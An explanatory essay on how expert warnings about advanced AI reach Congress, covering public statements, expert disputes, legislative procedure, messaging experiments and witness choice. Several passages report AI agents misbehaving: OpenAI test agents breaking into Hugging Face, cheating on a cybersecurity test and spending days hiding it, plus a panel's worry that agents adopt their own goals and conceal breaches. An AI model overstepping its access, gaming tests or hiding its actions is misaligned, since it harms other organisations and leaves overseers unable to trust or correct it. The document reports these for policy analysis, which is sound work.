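# Bringing expert warnings about advanced AI into legislatures and party politics

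## What the experts warn of and how a legislature takes up an issue

Since 2023, many leading computer scientists and the heads of several AI companies have warned publicly that advanced AI could cause enormous numbers of deaths or escape human control. Making rules that bind companies usually requires a legislature. Few legislators are computer scientists, so scientists testify and campaigners brief them. Other computer scientists, some just as eminent, tell the same legislators that the danger is imaginary. Aides draft bills, and party leaders decide which ones come to a vote.

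The warnings concern frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and for the companies that build them.

### What the experts fear

The simplest fear is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It found that criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in their attacks, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would, and nobody knows how much the difficulty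 of getting and handling the materials still holds people back.

An AI system can cause harm without anyone intending it, for example by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad advice. The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because a person has less chance to step in before the damage is done.

Loss of control, the fear that experts dispute most, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists three conditions for it that researchers have long named: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The UN General Assembly set up the panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs it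 and also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that all three conditions had come together. The two judgments seem to conflict partly because they define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The panel used it wherever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which can include an episode that people eventually ended. A legislator who hears witnesses disagree about whether loss of control has begun should ask what each of them means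 by it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

The terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" also matter when lawyers start drafting a bill. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival. A legislature can act on catastrophic risk without taking a position on existential risk.

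### Two public statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war already is. The preamble to its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the statement is deliberately short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help them do so. The signatories named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

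The signatories of the second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, ask for much more. The statement dates from 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would stay in place until there is firm public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such a system safely and keep it under control. The statement has at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

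*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists people from across American politics, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and evangelical leaders. Hinton and Bengio appear again, but the announcement does not name the chief executives who signed in 2023. Their absence is unsurprising, since the text would forbid what several of their companies say they are trying to build.

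Neither text resembles a bill. The 2023 sentence sets a priority but leaves open what anyone should do, which is presumably why people with opposed interests could all sign. The 2025 statement does name an action, but a drafter would want to know who certifies a "broad scientific consensus" and how much dissent would prevent one. Even its supporters read it differently. The text uses the word "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described it in Hardin's announcement as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

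### Where the experts disagree

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for the work behind today's AI. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of a start-up, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the July break-in was "totally preventable". He said the agents did what their operators had asked. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He also thinks company heads who talk of AI killing everyone frighten the public and damage their own industry.

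Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, attacks the idea of superintelligence itself. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), Jordan says Hinton reasons that we have worked out how the brain learns, that we can reproduce this in silicon and copy the result at will, and that the copies can pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Jordan is also suspicious of the companies, and regards their calls for regulation as "theater" by firms that want to look virtuous and shape the rules themselves. That suspicion is a reason to discount an executive's testimony, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real and doesn't apply to the academics who give the same warning.

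Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to the emphasis on human extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, and that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed sceptical case. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, but not as a separate species with a will of its own. After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still see the incidents mainly as a security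 failure, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They recommend putting more money into controlling agents from outside, which they expect to do more good than further work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

The two camps agree more about the July attack than about what happens next. The "default interpretation" of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is also LeCun's view. If the problem is sloppy engineering, competent engineering solves it. But the panel also raises a worse possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In that case, a safeguard that works this year may fail against a later agent that understands it and plans around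 it.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, so society gets warnings early enough to respond. Probably the most useful question a committee could ask both sides is whether this will stay true as agents get better at concealment, because evidence could change the answer.

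Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers another way to sort the testimony. Predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. A witness may accept the predicted direction but reject the claim that superintelligence will arrive "within a few years."

Experts can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still support new laws. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. People disagree about when to legislate because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

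### How a bill becomes law in Congress

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can sponsor a bill by introducing it. This takes little effort, and thousands of bills in each two-year Congress get no further. The bill goes to a committee, where the chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to schedule a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it.

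A bill that gets out of committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control. In the House, those leaders are the Speaker and the leadership team, and in the Senate, the majority leader. The Senate can pass a bill by simple majority, but most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, so 41 can block them. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If a bill hasn't completed this process when the Congress ends, it dies and its sponsor has to start over.

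In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally has a majority in the elected chamber and controls most of its timetable, so bills that ministers support usually pass and others seldom get time. Campaigners there have to persuade the government, while campaigners in Washington have to get a bill past a series of people who can each block it.

The November 2026 elections replaced some of those people. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers and take control on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then chair the committees, run the floor and have the power of subpoena, which compels witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. The 60-vote rule and President Trump's veto remain.

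### From 2023 to December 2026

The Senate's first long examination of AI produced very little on extinction. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, spent months convening briefings with dozens of technology executives, civil society groups and experts, and in May 2024 published a bipartisan road map for AI legislation. Existential risk comes up once in the road map and its accompanying material, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. The passage records that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm, while others were more optimistic. The senators left legislation to the regular committees.

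Lobbying may be part of the explanation. IBM's chief privacy officer had told one of the briefings that AI posed no existential risk and that the country needed no licensing regime, and the company preferred to let the courts hold developers liable for harm. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on lobbying Congress in 2023, though that sum covers many issues besides AI. Another reason was the slow pace of Congress. Senator Mitt Romney, who wanted federal oversight of the largest models, told Roll Call that Congress moves "as slow as molasses", above all in an election year. The senators had also heard experts disagree, and said so. But they gave no reason in the single passage for leaving the matter there, so an outsider can't tell whether they weighed the warning or set it aside.

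The main turning points run as follows.

- May 2023: AI scientists and company heads sign the extinction-risk statement.
- August 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, propose federal licences for advanced models.
- November 2023: World leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, ask for an international scientific assessment.
- May 2024: The Senate road map largely sidesteps existential risk.
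- October 2025: The superintelligence statement appears.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; by mid-August members of Congress are demanding urgent action, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report.
- September 2026: The UN panel publishes its findings, and two days later Bengio calls uncontrolled AI "an unprecedented threat" before the Security Council, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.
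- November 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- December 2026: Two Democrats and a Republican move to launch a House caucus on AI safety, the first in Congress to focus on the risks of advanced systems, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Stages of uptake

People who try to bring expert warnings about AI into politics tend to announce progress whenever a politician mentions AI. A scale with a visible sign for each step makes it harder for them to overestimate their progress.

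| Stage | Observable sign | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Members raise the subject in hearings, letters or interviews | Press coverage of the warning |
| Understanding | A member can put both the warning and the best objection to it in plain words | Repeating a campaign's phrase |
| Public position | A member states on the record what the government should do | Expressing concern |
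| Bill text | A sponsor introduces a bill with definitions and duties | Announcing a framework |
| Recorded vote | The clerk publishes how each member voted | A voice vote, which leaves no names |
| Law | The president signs, or both chambers override a veto | Passage in one chamber |
| Enforcement | A regulator or court makes a company change its conduct or pay | A statute that nobody has the staff to apply |

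Members don't always take the steps in order. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, signed the 2023 statement. A year later he told Roll Call that "we're still gathering data" on some of the gravest dangers, such as AI instructions for a better chemical or biological weapon. Lieu took a public position while still working out the problem, which is no discredit to him. Romney and three other senators published a framework in April 2024, which on this scale is a public position and not yet a bill.

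Public support for an issue does not show how far a legislature has taken it up. A Newsweek article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, but it also reports that bills on the subject are still in committee.

The scale measures how far a warning has advanced, not how well anyone has examined it. Suppose a committee hears Bengio and Jordan together, presses each on the other's best argument, considers what a licensing bill would cost and whom it would cover, and then votes the bill down and publishes its reasons. The warning has got no further than a recorded vote, but the committee has done its job. If Congress instead passed the same bill in the week after an alarming incident, before anyone had asked whether the licences would have prevented it, the warning would rank higher on the scale despite having been examined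 less carefully.

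## Stating the warning so that a legislator can use it

The 2023 extinction statement doesn't include a policy, so anyone briefing a legislator has to propose one and decide how alarming to sound. Campaigners often argue about tone and rely mostly on surveys of the general public, but at least one large experiment had legislators as its subjects.

### An experiment with state legislators

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed every state legislative office in the United States, more than 7,300 of them. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories about AI hold lawmakers' attention as well as expert information does. They registered their design in advance and sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random.

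Each email contained a story, a neutral factual summary with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank with a link to its website. Its theme was either economic and geopolitical competition or ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited offices to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

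Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical theme did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, and so did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

Those percentages are relative. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had clicked, a 34% rise would bring that to 67. We also learn little from a click about who clicked or what came of it. An aide may have opened the story, closed it a minute later and never mentioned it to the member. A click therefore counts only as attention, the lowest stage on the scale of uptake. Catastrophe was not one of the themes, so we can't infer from the experiment how offices would have treated a warning about it. The experiment does suggest that a scientist loses nothing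 by telling a legislator a true story alongside the data.

It would be better to measure something a legislator does in public. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran such an experiment in a Southern state legislature, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He randomly chose which legislators received information about a bill, and in-person briefings made them more likely to cosponsor it. Repeating the experiment with warnings about AI would settle much of the argument that follows.

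### "Extinction" or a milder word

The evidence against using the word "extinction" comes from testing messages on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages on six themes and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented event to their own lives.

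Extinction was also the least effective warning in a British trial. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, the Social Change Lab asked 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Job loss had scored highest in the American survey, so the results differ on which warning works best.

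Neither shows that the word puts people off. The American method forces a ranking, so some theme has to lose even if people find all six persuasive. More importantly, legislators, unlike petition signers, can question the person who brings the warning and act on the answer. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers the campaign group ControlAI met in Britain backed a statement acknowledging extinction risk, although others had predicted that no lawmaker would accept that wording. The technology founder concedes this, and objects only to using the word to build public pressure.

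Many of the scientists fear human extinction, and an adviser who softens this to "serious challenges" misreports them.

Strong language can persuade people too easily, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 attendees who answered the same survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience chose to come and the sample is small, so I would not rely much on the exact figures, and campaigners shouldn't either. But most legislators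 are new to the subject, and if newcomers change their minds this easily, persuading a legislator is weak evidence that the argument was good.

It is safest to attribute the word "extinction" to those who used it. A legislator can check in a minute that "the people who run the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction," whereas saying "AI will cause extinction" invites an argument the adviser may not be qualified to win. In the bill itself, "catastrophic risk" is usually enough, and it may reach people whom "extinction" does not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

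### A probability or a mechanism

In September 2026, researchers' estimates of the odds of an AI disaster reached a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of the best-known ones, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes others. By contrast, Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told a conference in Miami that the risk is close to zero, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026).

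| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
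| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey at top AI conferences | At least 10% | An "extremely bad" outcome, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
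| Clément Delangue | Near zero | AI causes human extinction | Sina |

These people are not all answering the same question. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, while the survey question includes a condition. A civilisation could also suffer a catastrophe that most people survive. Averaging the figures, or quoting the highest as "what experts say", would therefore give a meaningless number.

Still, a number is useful because "a serious risk" can mean one in five or one in a million, and a figure tells the committee which the witness means. But listeners can misread the figure. Inside a lab, Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To anyone else it sounds like an engineer's failure rate, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Some people took Hubinger's figure for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's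 stock market listing.

An explanation of how the harm would come about gives a legislator something to interrupt. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", with less and less human supervision. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the senators that models already reason in ways people can't fully read, and that researchers have no reliable fix. Liu (2026) reports both statements in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. A senator who has heard them can ask who supervises the automated research, or whether a developer should have to keep a model's reasoning readable. It is hard to think of equally specific questions to ask about a bare probability such as "10%".

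But detail can make a story seem likelier than it is. The writer also has to choose verbs carefully. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a very popular account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing had to improve, but called the account "dangerously misleading" because of its language. Marcus (2026) sided with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Human-like descriptions may make speculative dangers feel vivid, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), though researchers have yet to establish how much difference they make. A plain statement such as "The agents gained access to another company's systems without permission" still gives a legislator the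 necessary information.

Whether a warning needs to include a probability depends on the policy it supports. A rule that companies must report serious incidents makes sense whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 25%, so an adviser who wants that rule can leave the odds out and avoid a quarrel about them. Someone asking for a ban on superintelligence needs to give the odds, because the case for giving up its benefits depends heavily on how likely the disaster is.

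### A forecast or a documented incident

Legislators find it easier to act on something that has happened. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue onto the agenda, and two incidents in 2026 might qualify.

In December 2025 Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director about Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 organisations with little human help. They urged the director to keep coordinating with Congress (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of those flaws were still unpatched.

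Five weeks later, 35 members of the House, from both parties, wrote to the same director. Their letter of 13 May (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) is a good model of how to turn a worry into a request. The signers set out what Anthropic reported, without mentioning extinction, and make seven requests, including a plan to handle the large number of newly found flaws, a process for spotting sudden jumps in AI capability, and a list of obstacles that only Congress can remove. They name the agencies that should do the work and ask for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

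The letter also avoids the dispute about timing. The members write that federal agencies must be able to recognise important new capabilities and respond "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", so even someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly can sign it. Yet the letter goes well beyond software flaws. It also covers AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, which is the source of much of the fear about loss of control.

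The members may have picked the wrong recipient, since Lawfare doubts that the director's office was driving the White House's response to Mythos. They were also responding to a company's description of its own product, which a committee would want someone else to check.

The July incident was harder to dismiss because it had a victim. Liu reports testimony about it from Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 10,000 agents, and that roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

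House Democrats responded first. On 10 August, 29 of them signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own agents. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers asked how the agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them, and called for congressional hearings. Unlike the May letter, these came from one party even though the incident was more serious, so severity alone does not produce a coalition.

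On 10 September the Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. In its reply, also reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), OpenAI called the incident an important moment for AI safety and pointed to its own published investigation. Hawley's letter contained 16 questions, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

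The dates suggest that the incident was not the only cause of the senators' response. Hawley acted some seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and two days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley used recent warnings of existential risk to support the inquiry. LaCasse relays a report that three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, largely because of Coxon. The incident gave the senators something specific to investigate, and the warning seems to have made it urgent, so advocates are better off using both.

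Incidents have drawbacks as evidence. Early accounts can be wrong, and the company involved holds most of the facts. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, that words such as "hacking" and "cheating" mislead, and that the panic came from uncritically accepting the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. An incident proves that something happened but not what it means. Legislators may also be tempted to write a rule that addresses only the most recent incident. Known incidents are probably an incomplete record, and Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that companies may never report many of them. The possibility of unreported incidents is itself an argument for a law, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

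### Distant harms or present ones

Some critics would rather legislators heard less about catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. These critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, faked images and lost jobs, which suits the companies responsible for them.

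In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this with three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

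As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if the critics were right. The third experiment showed a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

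One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, though it included no Britons. Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

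That is good evidence about individuals and answers the simplest version of the objection, but it is much weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can rate every danger as serious without choosing between them, whereas a committee that spends its morning on rogue agents can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites other researchers who believe that influential governance agendas have drawn attention away from documented harms.

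*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the objection premise by premise and finds its causal steps doubtful. Talk of extinction may not have caused the boom in AI investment, for instance, because ChatGPT could have caused both. The record in Congress gives another reason for doubt. ABC News points out that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed there for years, and that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, so talk of extinction is a poor explanation for Congress's inaction. At the September hearing on rogue agents, moreover, one witness spent his time on an attempted attack on a Mexican water utility and on the thin staffing of small American ones. Concern about a more exotic problem brought these present ones before Congress.

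The opposite strategy is to lead with present harms and let the rest follow. Research on public discussion of AI gives this some support. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. Congressional attention tended to follow public discussion, but only when the public was discussing the economic side of AI. The technology founder's essay offers a British precedent. Outrage over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than cases like hers.

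But a law about chatbots for children may do nothing about an agent that evades its developer's controls. A campaigner who worries about such agents but talks only about chatbots also risks being found out, and legislators remember advisers who were not candid with them. The approach works best where one duty covers both kinds of harm. Hawley's rule at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it", applies to a small company's stolen data this year and to a wrecked power grid later.

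### From a percentage to a decision

*AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for members of Congress, states, "Anthropic's CEO estimates a 10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe." The figure is real, but the reader doesn't learn what would happen, why Amodei thinks so or who disagrees. The handout also asks Congress to act now, which could mean almost anything. Here is the same warning in a form a legislator could use.

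> AI companies are building agents that work on their own for long periods, and nobody can yet reliably keep such agents within the limits their developers intend. If the agents become much more capable before that changes, one of them could kill large numbers of people or disable critical infrastructure. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, during a test. This shows that agents can go beyond their limits and do real damage, but not that they could cause mass deaths. Nobody can calculate the odds of a catastrophe, because there is no track record. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has guessed 10 to 25%. Other experts' guesses start near zero, and they don't all refer to the same outcome. Among the main dissenters, Yann LeCun and others blame the July break-in on poor security, which known precautions would have fixed, and Clément Delangue,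 who runs Hugging Face, thinks extinction very unlikely and sees the real danger in AI development behind closed doors. The decision for legislators is whether to require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a federal agency and to let independent evaluators test those models before release.

The percentage now appears in the section on uncertainty, where it belongs, rather than in the headline. An aide should know that both the claim and the dissent come from people with a stake in the question. Amodei's company sells the technology he warns about, and Delangue's depends on open development.

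The dissenters might accept this decision, because mandatory reporting would show whether the July incident was only sloppy security or an early sign of something worse. A request to ban superintelligence would need a different sheet, with far more under "evidence", because LeCun and Delangue could not support a ban given their view of the facts.

A legislator's first objection may be about competition with China rather than the science. At the September hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not hold back if American companies did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. An adviser should have an answer ready. For this decision, the answer is that reporting an incident after it happens takes little time away from building the next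 model. The adviser should also acknowledge, before an opponent raises it, that testing before release could cause real delay.

The request at the end of the warning also has to suit the person reading it. A committee chair can schedule a hearing on incident reports or write to a company for its records, while a backbencher can cosponsor a bill. Representative Ted Lieu, who already wants a "kill switch" in federal law, needs the draft wording and the strongest technical objection to it far more than another paragraph on why AI might be dangerous.

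## Choosing who speaks: scientists, executives and former employees

A hearing has room for only a few witnesses, and busy legislators often judge a warning by the person who delivers it. An aide drawing up a witness list can choose among academic scientists, company leaders, current and former employees, and independent evaluators. Each knows some things first-hand, guesses at others, and has something to gain. The events of September 2026 show how much the messenger can matter.

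### The Coxon resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, when a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. ABC13 Houston's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left.

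Coxon's full argument is less lurid than the quotations. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

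Two people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct. He thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, quoted in Common Dreams, said people who fear extinction keep building AI because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

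Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. *AI could kill all humans* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier employee warnings and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. The responses below come from that article, Solender, and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

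| Lawmaker | Response |
|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Pass his existing bipartisan bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" |
| Rep. Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Certify new models, make companies liable, add criminal penalties and create a federal agency |
| Sen. Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Set up a bipartisan select committee on AI |
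| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Call a special session on AI |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Address the risks through "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" |
| Sen. Ted Cruz (Republican) | Finish a bill on catastrophic risks with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar |
| Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican) | No sign of a broad push; scheduled a narrow bill on data centres |
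| An unnamed senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee | "I think he's wrong" |

The bill that Gold's sources thought was the only one with a chance before 2027 predates Coxon's resignation. Thune told Reuters in July that he had already been working on it for some time. Cruz described it as covering "biological or nuclear threats", whereas Coxon was worried about AI that improves itself and escapes control. The resignation may have sped up the bill without changing what it was about. Common Dreams also quotes a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology, which Cruz chairs, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

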